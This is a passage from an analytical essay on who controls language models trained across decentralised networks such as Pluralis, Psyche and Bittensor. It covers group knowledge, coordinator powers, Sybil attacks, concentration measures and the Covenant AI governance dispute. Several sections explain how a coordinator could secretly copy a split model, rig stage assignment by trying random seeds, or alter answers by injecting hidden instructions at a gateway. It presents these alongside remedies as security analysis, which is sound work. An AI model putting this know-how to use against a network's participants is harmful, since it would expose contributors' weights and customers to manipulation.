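- D knows that B knows *n* and that C knows *o*, and that *n* and *o* together imply *p*.
- E knows that D knows *p*.

Nobody in the chain has all the evidence for *p*. Hardwig sees two ways to avoid the conclusion that much of science is not knowledge. D and E may know *p* "vicariously", by relying on people who have evidence they lack. Or the community of five knows *p*, and its members are entitled to say "we know" but not "I know".

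We don't have to accept either option. *Group agency and epistemic dependency* argues that we can credit a group with a belief without denying it to the members, who can rely on the group as they would on an expert. Faulkner accepts that there is collective knowledge in such cases but denies that there has to be a collective that knows it. For logicians, the five in the chain have distributed knowledge of *p* because *p* follows from what they know between them, and this requires no group mind.

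### Facts that no member is aware of

In the chain, at least D and E believe *p*. The philosopher Alexander Bird goes further and argues that a community can know something that none of its members has in mind. Povich's *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* describes the two cases Bird's argument depends on. Dr N. publishes a discovery in a reputable journal, and after her death everyone forgets it. Dr Q. makes a discovery, tells nobody and dies. In both cases, no living person is aware of the result. Bird holds that the scientific community knows Dr N.'s discovery, because scientists can find it in the literature, but does not know Dr Q.'s.

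Bird sets three conditions for a group of this kind. It must produce statements, have procedures that make those statements likely to be true, and use them in its actions or further thinking. Science meets these conditions through journals, peer review, and decisions that depend on published results. In *When is There a Group that Knows?*, Bird also asks when a collection of people forms something more than the sum of its members. Kallestrup (2025) explains that some philosophers look for joint commitments among the members, while others, including Hutchins and Bird, look for networks in which the members depend on one another's thinking. Strangers who rent out their graphics cards have few joint commitments, but their machines depend on each other completely.

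The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that knowledge should make it reasonable to act. Suppose scientists who have never heard of Dr N.'s result approve a drug that is safe only if the result is true. They are lucky, but their decision is not reasonable. Lackey argues that if the community really knew the result, acting on it would be reasonable. Povich replies that the community's action merely happens to agree with its knowledge. An individual can also know something and act without using it. If a trusted automatic system had found the article and recommended the drug because of it, the community would have acted on its knowledge, even if the official who approved the drug had never read the article.

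Lackey also compares the forgotten article to an unopened letter in which a friend confesses to a crime. Someone with the letter on their desk could find out about the crime but does not yet know about it. Povich answers that the comparison assumes what Lackey has to prove. He thinks the article is, for the community, more like a memory that someone has not recalled for years.

Another objection is that if most scientists came to believe the opposite of what Dr N. found, it would be odd to insist that the community still knew she was right. Povich suggests that the easily available article might instead undermine the newer belief. He also allows that the two might cancel out if there were misleading evidence against her finding, in which case the community would know less than Bird supposes.

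The case that bears most directly on divided models involves three police officers in Chicago. One knows that a boy called Jimmy is missing, another knows which T-shirt he was wearing, and a third has seen a boy in such a shirt walking with a man. None knows what the others know. Lackey uses the case to argue that available information is not enough for group knowledge, since it would be strange to say that the police knew where Jimmy probably was. Hiller and Randall agree about the case, but they hold that a group knows something only if it has a working structure for bringing together information of that kind. If the officers had entered their reports in a computer that matched them and printed a warning, the police would have known, even if no officer had read it. They would not have known if the computer had broken down unnoticed, although every officer would have had the same thoughts.

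The three officers have distributed knowledge of Jimmy's probable whereabouts in either case, so the logicians' definition and Hiller and Randall's give different results here. The same difference exists between 20 fragments on disconnected drives and 20 stages that pass activations to each other. All the weights are present in both cases, but only the connected stages can use them.

Hiller and Randall describe a society of 1,000 people who each memorise a different 1,000 digits of pi, with a sheet of paper that lists the members in order. They argue that the society knows the first million digits and would lose that knowledge if someone destroyed the paper. The logicians' definition gives an absurd result here, because the digits of pi are the same in every possible situation, and so every member already counts as knowing all of them. In a divided model, the programs that send activations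 from stage to stage serve the same purpose as the paper. They do not need to store any weights, but without them the network stops working, at least until someone works out the order again.

Even on this account, it is doubtful that a network running a language model knows what it tells its customers. It has a working structure and produces statements, but Bird also requires procedures that make the statements likely to be true. Training a model to predict text rewards it for continuing a passage as its author did, whether or not the author was right. Later training and checking can make its answers more reliable, so a network that tested its answers would have a better claim to knowledge. Lackey's own account is stricter because it requires some of the members responsible for a group's belief to hold a justified belief themselves. On that view, a network does not know its answers if its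 owners never see them.

### Access to weights, answers and understanding

These disputes show why simply asking who "has" what a divided model has learned is misleading. A person may have the model's weights, its answers, or an understanding of what it learned, and having one does not guarantee having the others.

| Person or group | Weights | Answers | Understanding of what the model has learned |
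|---|---|---|---|
| 20 owners together, one per stage | all | yes | what they find out by study |
| One owner | a fragment | only as a customer | very little from the fragment alone |
| A customer | none | yes, while the network allows it | what the answers reveal |
| The owner of a server with an encrypted model | unreadable | none without the key | none |

Understanding is separate from the five powers, and none of them automatically provides it. A person who read the 8.6 billion weights of Pluralis-8B at one per second would need about 272 years, and would still not know whether the model could write a sonnet. The easiest way to find out is to ask it for one, which a customer can do without any weights. Someone with all the weights knows, in the logicians' sense, every answer the model would give, but in practice knows only the answers to questions they have tried.

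Customers can therefore understand a model's behaviour better than the people who store it. A company that sends a model a million test questions may know a good deal about where it fails, while the owners of the 20 stages know nothing about this. But the company learns only about the behaviour it thought to test. To study how the model arrives at its answers, a researcher normally also needs the weights or the activations, and in a divided network these are spread among many owners. The owner of one stage can examine the activations that pass through it, but may not know the original question or what the later stages do with the result.

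Owners who don't understand their part of a model are also limited in how they can change it. The ten owners of one stage can alter their weights whenever they like, and random changes would probably make the answers worse for everyone. Making the model better at chemistry or removing a particular ability is much harder, because they would have to know what their three layers contribute or train them using corrections sent back from the later stages. The later stages don't send corrections when the network is only answering questions.

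Understanding of a model can also be spread across a group. One researcher may know what text the model was trained on, another how it behaves in tests, and a third what a few of its layers do. As with the physics article, they rely on each other's work, and possibly none of them could explain the whole model. This can happen inside a single company that has every weight on its own machines.

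## What the coordinator of a network can do

A model split into 20 fragments on separate hard drives works only when someone connects them in the right order. In existing networks, the coordinator usually does this. Even if it stores no weights, its decisions can give it powers that would otherwise require 10 or 20 owners to act together.

### Eight functions

Coordinating a network involves eight functions, which one party may perform alone or several may share.

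| Function | What goes in | What comes out | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and updating the software | changes to the code | the program on every node | all five, if owners install it |
| Admitting nodes | applications | credentials or refusals | exclude, stop |
| Assigning stages | admitted nodes | a stage for each node | read |
| Choosing the text and the training goal | a collection of text, a measure of error | training examples | change |
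| Combining updates | weights or corrections from the nodes | averages | read, change |
| Scoring and paying | records of work | points, money or shares | exclude, indirectly |
| Storing checkpoints | saved weights | weights for newcomers and restarts | read, run, change |
| Running the gateway | customers' questions | answers | run, exclude |

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of centralisation, algorithmic and operational, which give different powers. Under algorithmic centralisation, the owner of the server that combines the updates handles the weights, and so can read or change them. Under operational centralisation, the organisation that directs the nodes mostly decides who takes part, so it can exclude people or stop the network, even if no central server combines the updates.

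### Software and admission

A coordinator that can update the software on every node could collect the model without holding any places in the network, by sending out a version that uploads each node's fragment. Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow* puts a stage of Pluralis-8B at about 900 million weights, which would take under two and a half minutes to send over a 200-megabit line at four bytes per weight. Other versions could replace the weights, refuse certain customers or shut the nodes down. In Pluralis' own tests of how well training survived nodes leaving, Avraham and colleagues made selected nodes quit by writing a signal into the network's shared directory.

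Updates have this effect only if owners install them. Contributors to Agora, the system behind Pluralis-8B, copy the program from a public repository, according to Pluralis' *Quick Start*. They can read the code first, and Pluralis cannot log in to their computers afterwards. But a coordinator that also controls admission can shut out owners who refuse an update. Pluralis-8B's admission service, the Authorizer, could check that each newcomer had an unmodified copy of the program, and it turned some applicants away because their copies were outdated or altered. The check is meant to keep out saboteurs, but it would also keep out an owner who had deleted an upload command.

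The Authorizer gives each node it admits a signed credential with an expiry date. Nodes check each other's credentials directly and refuse to connect to any node without a valid one. Pluralis can therefore remove a node by not renewing its credential. If it renewed none of them, the nodes that follow the rules would refuse to connect to each other once their credentials expired, and the network would stop. Pluralis would not need access to any of the machines to do this. Owners could rewrite their software to ignore the expiry dates, but the owners who did so would together need to hold every stage of the model to keep it running.

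Turning away newcomers would weaken a network more slowly. Without replacements, the network would lose half its contributors in under three days if they left as often as they did during Pluralis-8B and all were equally likely to leave.

Admission rules also determine who can hold a fragment. Pluralis limited the run to about 60 contributors at a time, and 89 per cent of the requests it rejected came when the run was full. It accepted only consumer graphics cards and one model of data-centre card, because it wanted to test the system in difficult conditions. It also required a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds, and *Quick Start* warns that machines outside North America are routinely rejected for this reason. Although these rules have technical reasons, Pluralis alone set them, and the operators could change such requirements during the run.

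### Twenty places out of 200

Assigning nodes to stages affects the speed of a run, because a pipeline is only as fast as its slowest stage. The Authorizer therefore sent each new node to a stage that needed more computing power. It kept the contributors to Pluralis-8B evenly spread, with about a fifth of them in each of the five middle stages throughout, but an even spread does not show who owns the nodes.

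Suppose the coordinator of the network of 20 stages with ten replicas each secretly owns 20 of the 200 places under 20 names. If it assigned places at random, its nodes would cover about 13 stages on average, and its chance of covering all 20 would be one in 16 million. By choosing the assignments, it can put one of its nodes in every stage and copy the whole model at once, so the smallest coalition that can read the model is one party instead of 20. Morphing doesn't prevent this, because all 20 fragments come from the same moment.

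The other owners would notice nothing unusual. Every stage would still have ten nodes, and if the coordinator shuffled the remaining 180 places fairly, each honest newcomer would still have the usual one-in-20 chance of joining any particular stage. Only someone who knew which nodes were the coordinator's could notice that they were spread perfectly evenly across the stages.

Publishing the draw does not stop the coordinator from rigging it either. Suppose the coordinator picks a random number, called a seed, and a public program turns it into a list of assignments that anyone can check. The coordinator can try seeds in private until one puts its 20 nodes in 20 different stages, then publish the resulting list, which will pass every check. This takes about 16 million attempts on average, which an ordinary computer can make in minutes.

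To be able to stop the network as well, the coordinator would need 29 places, ten in one stage and one in each of the others.

### Text, updates and saved copies

Whoever chooses the training text and the measure of error decides what a model learns, without needing to see its weights. For Pluralis-8B, the company chose FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and divided it into 10,080 parts. Programs called trainers took passages from these parts and sent them through the stages. Because contributors served only the middle stages, they received activations instead of text and had no direct way to check that the text was what the company had announced. This weakens Long's argument that decentralised training removes the risk of hidden flaws, since everyone knows the data and any alterations.

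The trainers stored no weights, but they handled more information than any contributor. Each stage returned its activations to the trainer, which passed them to the next stage, so the trainers had the input and output of every stage. Those inputs and outputs would be nearly ideal examples for training a replacement for a missing stage.

Weight averaging gave Pluralis more direct access. Nodes in the same stage averaged a twentieth of their weights at a time, but only the company's nodes did the calculation. Contributors sent them that part of their weights and received a correction to add. After 20 rounds, or about five and a half hours, a contributor had sent a complete fragment to the company's machines. A dishonest owner of those machines could also have returned false corrections, which the contributor's software would have added to its weights. Each middle stage had four averaging nodes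 rather than a single server, but they all belonged to Pluralis, which matters more for who can read or change the model.

Whoever stores the checkpoints has the same access in a more convenient form. When a contributor joins, the admission service gives its computer a web address for downloading a saved copy of its stage. Anyone who controls the storage for all the stages can read the whole model. With enough hardware, they can also run it or start a new network from the saved copies without the old participants. Altering the copies would be less effective, because a newcomer to Pluralis-8B spent 400 steps updating its weights with the current averages before its own weights counted. Most of the changes would therefore disappear unless the same party also controlled the averaging.

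### Scores and customers

A network that rewards contributors needs a record of who did what. Agora identifies contributors by their accounts with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and adds up the work of all the machines under each account. According to Pluralis, a node earns points for being present and, once it starts to process text, for its calculations. Pluralis also ties each node's cryptographic key to the account, so nobody can rejoin with the same key under another account. One person could still use several accounts, so the number of accounts is not a reliable count of the people involved.

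Points of this kind do not give anyone access to the model. Under Long's plan, however, contributors would receive credentials for using the model, so whoever recorded the contributions would largely decide who could use it. They could award credentials to nodes that had done no work, including their own, which would shrink everyone else's share.

The gateway gives its operator power over customers rather than contributors. The operator can ask the model anything and refuse any customer. The operator of a network's only gateway can cut off all customers at once, even if every node is still working. The operator can also change the answers without changing the weights, for instance by adding hidden instructions to questions or passing them to a cheaper model. Because every question and answer passes through the gateway, its operator is also in the best position to use them to train a copy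 of the model.

### How existing networks divide the work

Snewin, Avraham and colleagues, and Pluralis' *Training Architecture* describe three generations of the company's system. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains the design of the startup's network, Psyche, which moves much of the coordination to a public blockchain.

| Function | Node0 | Pluralis-8B | Pluralis-13B | Psyche |
|---|---|---|---|---|
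| Admitting nodes | the company | the company | the company | a public contract |
| Listing the nodes | a directory spread over the nodes | a directory spread over the nodes | a company server | a public contract |
| Passing on activations | trainers | trainers | the nodes themselves | not needed |
| Combining updates | the nodes of each stage | the company's nodes | the nodes of each stage | every participant |

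Node0 grew out of Hivemind, an open-source project for training models on volunteers' computers. Snewin credits Hivemind with the shared directory and with methods that let nodes average their results among themselves. Neither the directory nor the averaging needs a company server. Long notes that anyone can take the trained weights from a Hivemind run, so its organisers have little power over the finished model. They may still control who takes part. For example, only participants on an approved list could join the 2021 volunteer run that trained a model of 72.5 million weights.

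Pluralis added its own admission service in Node0 and took over more functions in Pluralis-8B, including averaging. In Node0, some nodes had managed to average their results with only 10 per cent of their peers. If a node that calculates averages drops out, its part of the weights stays unaveraged across the whole stage, so Pluralis gave the task to its own more reliable machines. Newcomers to Node0 had downloaded their weights from other nodes, but those who joined Pluralis-8B got saved copies from the company's cloud storage, so the averaging machines did not have to send the weights to every newcomer.

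Unreliable nodes also slowed the shared directory. After contributors joined Pluralis-8B, storing or looking up an entry took nine to ten times as long, because requests often had to pass through slow home connections. Pluralis-13B replaced the directory with the Metadata Store, so nodes now find each other through a central service on the company's infrastructure. At the same time, the routing of activations became less centralised, because nodes began to send them directly to the next stage instead of through trainers.

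The company's control of the directory gives it power over the nodes. In the current design, each node fetches the list of the next stage's members from the Metadata Store about every 30 seconds. Nodes sign their own entries, so the company can't forge an entry for someone else's node, but it could leave entries out of the list a node receives and so steer activations towards its own machines. Each node also has information only about its own stage and the members of the next one, so owners who wanted to continue without the company would first have to find each other.

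Pluralis' *Overview* sets the goal that training should continue, though more slowly, even if a government got cloud contracts cancelled at short notice. A network that depends on one company's directory would struggle to keep training if the directory went offline. But *Overview* leaves defence against people who join to disrupt training for future work. Until that defence exists, a network without an admission service would be easier to sabotage.

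Psyche's coordinator is a smart contract, a program on the Solana blockchain. It stores the list of participants and moves the training run from one phase to the next. It also provides the random numbers that determine which text each participant trains on and who checks the others' work. The contract removes a node if enough participants report that it has stopped responding. Training pauses if too few nodes or checkers remain, according to LambdaClass's *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*. Every participant loads the complete model, so the contract can stop the joint training but cannot take away anyone's copy.

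How much independence Psyche gets from its contract on Solana depends on who can change the contract's code. On Solana, whoever has a program's upgrade key can replace its code, unless they have permanently given up that right. *Democratizing AI* does not identify who has the key to Psyche's contract. If one company has it, that company can rewrite the rules almost as easily as on its own server, although outsiders can see that the code has changed. The contract also leaves important decisions to people. Nous Research chose the design and the training text for Psyche's first large model, Consilience, which has 40 billion weights. It later announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the network would train several new models.

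Prime Intellect could keep people out of the INTELLECT-1 run, but it could not stop those it admitted from keeping the model, because every approved site had a full copy. Kryś and colleagues cite the run as an example of a network that can reorganise itself when a machine fails, with replacement machines getting the information they need from other participants.

Among the networks compared here, coordinators have the least power over the weights where everyone gets a copy, because nobody can keep the model from the participants. Pluralis wants contributors to train the model without being able to leave with a copy, so its system has to control who gets which fragment, which the company has so far done itself. Long expects changes to such a model to require agreement among many participants under shared rules, but none of Pluralis' runs has worked that way.

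### Ways to limit the coordinator

Software updates, placement, averaging and checkpoints can each let one party read the whole model, so fixing only one is not enough. Each remedy also requires the participants to trust someone else.

Public randomness prevents the coordinator from choosing where nodes are placed. The network fixes the list of nodes, then draws their places using a number that nobody could choose or predict. A coordinator with 20 places again has only a one in 16 million chance of covering every stage. It would need 57 places for roughly even odds, but if it also controls admission, it can give itself 57. It may need fewer if it can restart the network and draw again. With 40 places, its chance is about 8 per cent per draw, so it would succeed after 13 draws on average. Participants therefore have to trust whoever admits nodes, produces the random number and decides when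 to hold a draw.

A network can also require several signatures for each software update. CrunchDAO, another network on Solana, strongly recommends this kind of shared control for its coordinators' keys. If every node requires signatures from four of seven signers, no single person can install a harmful update. Any four signers together can still install one, or block an urgent repair by refusing to sign. The protection depends on the signers being independent, so it is weak if one company employs all seven. Participants must also trust the first version of the program, because it contains the code that checks the signatures.

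A signature shows who approved an update but not what the update does. If the software is reproducible, anyone can build it from the published source code and check that the result matches the file the coordinator distributes, so the coordinator can't secretly add anything that isn't in that code. But most owners will not read the code and have to trust the few who do. Reproducible software also doesn't show owners what is running on the coordinator's own servers. The Authorizer can check contributors' software, but the published design gives contributors no similar way to check the Authorizer. Sealed hardware could give them one, if they trust the chip maker.

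If several gateways competed, a customer cut off by one operator could go to another. But every gateway would see its own customers' questions and could use the answers to train a copy of the model. Contributors who depend on income from the model might therefore prefer fewer gateways. The gateways would also need an up-to-date list of working nodes. If they all got it from the coordinator's directory, the coordinator could still shut out any gateway.

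## How concentrated control is in practice

Random draws and shared signatures restrain a coordinator only if the other participants are independent of it. Anyone can count a network's nodes, accounts or keys, but it is much harder to find out how many people control them.

### Many names, one party

The computer scientist John Douceur explained why in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He considered a network in which computers know each other only from the messages they exchange. One computer can test another by setting it a task that takes real resources, such as solving a puzzle or storing a lot of data. Douceur showed that such tests limit how many names one party can use, but don't limit everyone to one. A party with the resources of 20 minimal computers can pass as 20 participants. The tests also have to happen at the same time, or one machine can pass them one after another under any number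 of names.

Members could vouch for newcomers instead, but an attacker with enough accepted identities could then vouch for any number of new ones. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having nearly equal resources.

Many networks require participants to lock up money, called a stake. If votes are proportional to stake, a party that splits 40 tokens among eight accounts still has 40 votes, so it gains nothing by using false names. But a rich party can still outvote everyone else. Stake also protects a divided model poorly, because a party that can afford 20 deposits gets 20 places in the network and perhaps 20 different fragments.

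Proof of hardware requires each node to show that it has its own processor, either by passing a test at the same time as the others or by using a key built into the chip. This stops someone from running 200 nodes on one computer, but a company that owns 200 graphics cards, or rents them briefly, still counts as 200 participants.

Identity checks come closest to counting people, because somebody examines passports or company registers. But one person can pay others to register, and a company can register its subsidiaries. Whoever does the checking can also turn people away, which gives them the coordinator's power over admission.

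### Measuring concentration

Suppose nine parties share the votes in a network. One has 40 per cent, one has 15, two have 10 each and five have 5 each. The simplest measure of concentration is the number of parties in the smallest group with a majority. Here it is two, because the largest two parties together have 55 per cent.

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

40² + 15² + 10² + 10² + 5 × 5² = 2,150.

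The index reaches 10,000 when one party has everything. With *n* equal parties it is 10,000 ÷ *n*, so an index of 2,150 corresponds to between four and five equal parties.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality as the average difference between two parties' shares, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one party out of many has everything. It is 0.41 for the nine parties.

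All three measures can mislead an observer who counts accounts instead of parties.

| Situation | Smallest majority | Herfindahl index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine independent parties | 2 | 2,150 | 0.41 |
| The two largest are secretly one party | 1 | 3,350 | 0.49 |
| The largest splits its votes among eight accounts, and observers count accounts | 7 | 750 | 0.17 |
| 91 accounts without any votes join the nine | 2 | 2,150 | 0.95 |

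In the second row, a single party controls the network, but an observer who doesn't know about the link would still report the figures in the first row. In the third row, the votes look widely spread although nothing has changed. In the last row, control looks more concentrated than it is, because adding accounts that have no influence more than doubles the Gini coefficient and reduces the two largest parties from 22 per cent of all accounts to 2 per cent.

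### Stake and pay on Bittensor

Bittensor, the blockchain network on which Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, pays for AI work in its own token, TAO. It consists of markets called subnets, each for one kind of work, such as training a model or generating images. In each subnet, miners do the work and validators score it. A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, which includes tokens that other people have delegated to it.

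Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, explain how the scores turn into pay. For each miner, the network finds the highest score supported by validators with at least half of the stake, and cuts any higher score to that level. Suppose the nine parties above are validators. If the two largest, with 55 per cent of the stake, give a miner 2 out of 10 and the other seven give it 8, all nine scores become 2. If the two largest give 8 and the others give 2, the network cuts nothing and the weighted average is 5.3. Validators with a majority of the stake can therefore hold down any miner's pay by themselves, and can raise it considerably.

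This is power over money, not directly over a model. Each contributor to Covenant-72B had a full copy of the weights, whatever its score.

Lui and Sun, who work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, collected daily records from all 64 subnets between 20 March 2023 and 12 February 2025. The 6.7 million records cover 121,567 wallets. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets had 90 per cent of the stake, and they had less than half in only three subnets. The average Gini coefficient for stake was 0.98. Rewards were more evenly spread, and the richest 1 per cent received 24 per cent of them in the median subnet.

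Percentages of wallets are hard to interpret without knowing who the other wallets belong to. Some of these subnets had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, but *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) reports that a subnet has room for only 256 participants at a time. The larger counts must therefore include many wallets of past participants. Like the 91 empty accounts, these wallets make the Gini coefficient and the percentages look more extreme.

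The Herfindahl index is less sensitive to this. Its median was 886 on the scale used above, about the same as for 11 equal holders, six of whom would form a majority. Lui and Sun also followed the network over time and report that 1 to 2 per cent of wallets were typically enough for a majority throughout, which would be three to five wallets in a full subnet of 256. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest a handful of wallets could usually decide what everyone else earned. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

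Miners' rewards also tracked their stake more closely than their trust scores. In most subnets, rewards had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with stake, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 with trust scores. Trust scores come from the validators, so they are not an independent measure of quality.

As a remedy, Lui and Sun propose ignoring any part of a wallet's stake above the 88th percentile. In their data, this raised the share of wallets typically needed for a majority from 1 or 2 per cent to about 20 per cent. The calculation assumes that large holders would each keep their tokens in one wallet. If a network counted at most 10 votes per wallet, the owner of the 40 votes in the example could split them across four wallets and have all 40 counted.

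### Bittensor in 2026

The 2025 data end the day before Bittensor changed how it divides new TAO among subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided this by a stake-weighted vote. Since February 2025, each subnet has had its own token, which investors buy with TAO, and their purchases and sales have determined the subnet's share. By 2026 there were 128 subnets.

*State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) finds that a few large holders still matter a great deal. In many subnets, the top 20 to 50 holders had most of the tokens in circulation. In more than a third, the top 20 accounted for much of a week's trading, and only nine subnets had more than 1,000 traders that week. Gaspar works for the trading firm FalconX and owns the company that supplied some of the data, and so would gain from more interest in Bittensor. These figures describe investors, not validators, so they don't show whether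 the majorities Lui and Sun measured have grown or shrunk.

Gaspar also notes that one holder may use several addresses. Conversely, one validator's stake may belong to many people. In May 2026, half of all TAO was staked on Bittensor's root network, where the second-largest validator was the exchange Kraken, which may hold tokens for many customers. Kraken decides how to use all the stake it holds, so it counts as one party in voting.

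### Three keys

On Bittensor, the holder of a permission called sudo can replace the network's program and change any of its rules, regardless of stake. According to Bittensor's *Governance* (2026), the Triumvirate has this permission. The Triumvirate is a shared account with three keys, all belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind the network's early development. Two of the three signatures are enough, so as few as two people can change the rules for all 128 subnets. If the foundation can tell its signers what to do, it can make these changes alone.

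Bittensor's documentation from December 2024 describes a second body, a Senate of leading validators, whose majority had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals. The Senate's code is no longer part of the network's program, and by mid-2026 there was no voting on the blockchain at all. On another page, Bittensor calls control by the Triumvirate a "centralized model" that the network needs to replace.

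### The departure of Covenant AI

Covenant AI ran three Bittensor subnets, Templar, Basilica and Grail. Templar produced the model Covenant-72B, and the price of TAO, Bittensor's token, rose by about 90 per cent in the month the model's success became known. On 9 April 2026, Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced on X that the company was leaving Bittensor. His main charge, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), was that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves "maintains effective control over the triumvirate" and makes changes whenever he likes. Dare also accused Steeves of four hostile acts against Covenant.

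Steeves answered these the next day, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) recounts.

| Dare's allegation | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended the new tokens due to Covenant's subnets | He cannot do that. He sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because they were not running, which affected their share as any sale would |
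| He took away Covenant's power to moderate its own channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, and later restored the ability |
| He declared Covenant's infrastructure obsolete | He was "not even sure what this one means" |
| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on Covenant | The sales came to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and he has the same right to trade as anyone |

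Steeves did not respond to the charge that he controls the Triumvirate.

TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of Dare's announcement and later to about $262. Dare's own sales probably contributed. According to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026), the blockchain shows transfers of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO from Dare's wallets within hours of the announcement. This TAO, worth roughly $10 million, came from selling Covenant's subnet tokens. Gaspar reports that the three subnets' tokens lost as much as 40 per cent almost instantly. Many people on the network called this a planned exit at investors' expense. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* reports that several owners of other subnets defended Steeves by name, and one wrote that their project would not exist without his support. TAO Daily considers this striking because the owners had commercial reasons to stay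 neutral. They also had reasons to take his side, since the value of their tokens depends on confidence in Bittensor.

### What the records can settle

Dare and Steeves may both be partly right about the lost income. Each subnet has a pool of TAO and subnet tokens, run by a program that keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 TAO and 10,000 subnet tokens, so a token costs 0.1 TAO. If someone sells enough tokens to take out 50 TAO, or 5 per cent, the pool is left with 950 TAO and 10,526 tokens, and the price falls by nearly 10 per cent, to about 0.09 TAO. Maymin derives the general rule that a small trade moves the price by about twice its share of the pool.

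In April 2026, a subnet's share of new TAO also depended on how much TAO investors had recently moved into or out of it, and the weight of each day's trades halved every 30 days. Steeves, or any other large investor, could therefore have reduced Covenant's income for months just by selling, without any special permission. Trading records cannot show whether Steeves meant to punish Covenant.

His claim that he could not suspend payments is true if he had only one of the three keys. Two signers together could have changed the payment rules, but none of the reports identifies an upgrade that changed them for Covenant.

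The best evidence about the Triumvirate comes from Tao Papers, a website that appeared on the same day as Dare's statement. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* (2026) summarises the site's analysis of 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026. According to Tao Papers, 38 of them came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, which also supplied the first signature. The site also claims that the other two signers added theirs within minutes, without any documented public discussion.

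Outsiders can check the order and timing of the signatures on the blockchain, but the claim that the infrastructure belonged to Steeves is the website's inference. Signing within minutes is consistent with two signers who approve whatever Steeves sends them, but also with three colleagues who have already reviewed the code together and agreed on the change in a private call. In either case, the rules require one other signature, so Steeves controls the network alone only as long as another signer always provides it.

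Steeves has conceded part of Dare's criticism in TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search*, where he says that the chain is not fully decentralised and that Bittensor cannot call itself permissionless while a small group controls it. His formal title is a poor guide to his influence. When he stepped down as the foundation's chief executive, he said that "not much will change" except his legal authority, and that he would keep writing the chain's code (TAO Daily, *Const Follows the Satoshi Arc, Steps Down as CEO of OpenTensor Foundation*; Const is his online name).

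### What changed afterwards

On the night Covenant left, Steeves announced that subnet owners would have to lock up their own tokens to keep their subnets. The developers had written this system, called conviction, a year earlier but left it switched off because they thought it demanded too much of owners, according to TAO Daily's *What Const Said About Conviction in Yesterday’s Novelty Search*. Bittensor's *Releases* lists it among the July 2026 upgrades.

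Anyone can lock tokens behind a key to raise its conviction score. At first, nobody could use the score to take over a subnet, according to TAO Daily's *Conviction is live. Here’s how to track which subnets are locking up*. Under the rules as of August, a challenger can claim a subnet only if the subnet is at least a year old and the challenger has a score above an 18 per cent threshold on a single key. Splitting tokens among many keys therefore doesn't help a challenger, though it would under the proposed cap on stake. Several people can still pool their tokens behind one key.

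The lock makes a sudden exit like Dare's harder. With the default setting, about 37 per cent of the tokens are still locked after 130 days, according to Bittensor's *v431 upgrade*. Gaspar points out that owners could still sell locked tokens through private deals. One critic objected that founders should not have to lock up tokens to keep control of what they built.

Bittensor also stopped basing payments on recent flows of money. The July upgrade ties each subnet's share to the average price of its token over time and penalizes subnets that destroy their miners' pay. A large holder can still push the price down by selling.

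These changes restrict subnet owners like Dare much more than they restrict the Triumvirate. In February, before the dispute, Steeves had presented plans for a new system of government that aimed for full decentralisation by the end of 2026. One of about 20 approved members would propose a change, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to agree. Up to 32 reviewers, drawn from the owners of the highest-priced subnets and the accounts with the most stake, would then have one to two days to cancel it.

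A change would not need the reviewers' approval, but they could block it. If all 32 seats were filled, blocking it would take 17 no votes, and anyone who did not vote would in effect be consenting. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) limits each key to one of the subnet owners' seats, but a party with several valuable subnets under different keys could win more than one seat.

A preview of Bittensor's *Governance* (2026), edited on 19 June, describes this system as live from 24 June. But the plan, updated in August, says the system is not yet running, and the list of releases up to October does not include it. Months after the dispute, two of the three keys were still enough to change the rules.

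### What outsiders can detect

On a public blockchain, anyone can look up the stake in each wallet and follow transfers between wallets. They can also see which keys approved a shared transaction and when. Taostats' *Bittensor · Multisig Guide* demonstrates this with four real transactions. If the first signer publishes only a hash of the transaction, the public cannot read the transaction itself until the last signature arrives.

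Upgrades have become easier to inspect since the dispute. The release notes in Rao Foundation's *github RaoFoundation/subtensor v452* state that the upgrade needs approval from both an automated build system and the Triumvirate. The program is also reproducible, so outsiders can see exactly what an upgrade changes. They still cannot tell who controls the build system's key or whether the signers read the code.

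Detecting that several wallets have the same owner is much harder. People on the network found Dare's wallet within hours, after two very large transfers. But an owner who pays for each wallet separately and never moves tokens between them leaves no such trail.

Private ties may not appear on the blockchain. Before the dispute, someone counting independent parties might well have listed Steeves and Covenant separately. Afterwards, the owner of another subnet said that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail, given Dare the key to Templar for free and helped pay for the work. kaijmorris, in *Conviction*, adds that Steeves worked on Templar's code and bought Covenant's places on the network. The stake records would not have shown that the best-known independent project on Bittensor had started with the co-founder's code and money.

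If each account has a single decision-maker, the number of parties needed for a majority is at most the number of accounts needed. It may be lower, because one party can own several accounts. Public records can therefore prove that control is concentrated, but not that it is dispersed.

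## Auditing the nodes and the whole model

Knowing who owns every node doesn't show whether the nodes do their assigned work or what the whole model can do. These two questions need separate audits. Even if every node calculates correctly, the model may have learned something dangerous from its training text. Testing the whole model isn't enough either, because it may answer every test question well even though a node's owner has secretly altered the fragment stored there.

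### Repeating a node's work

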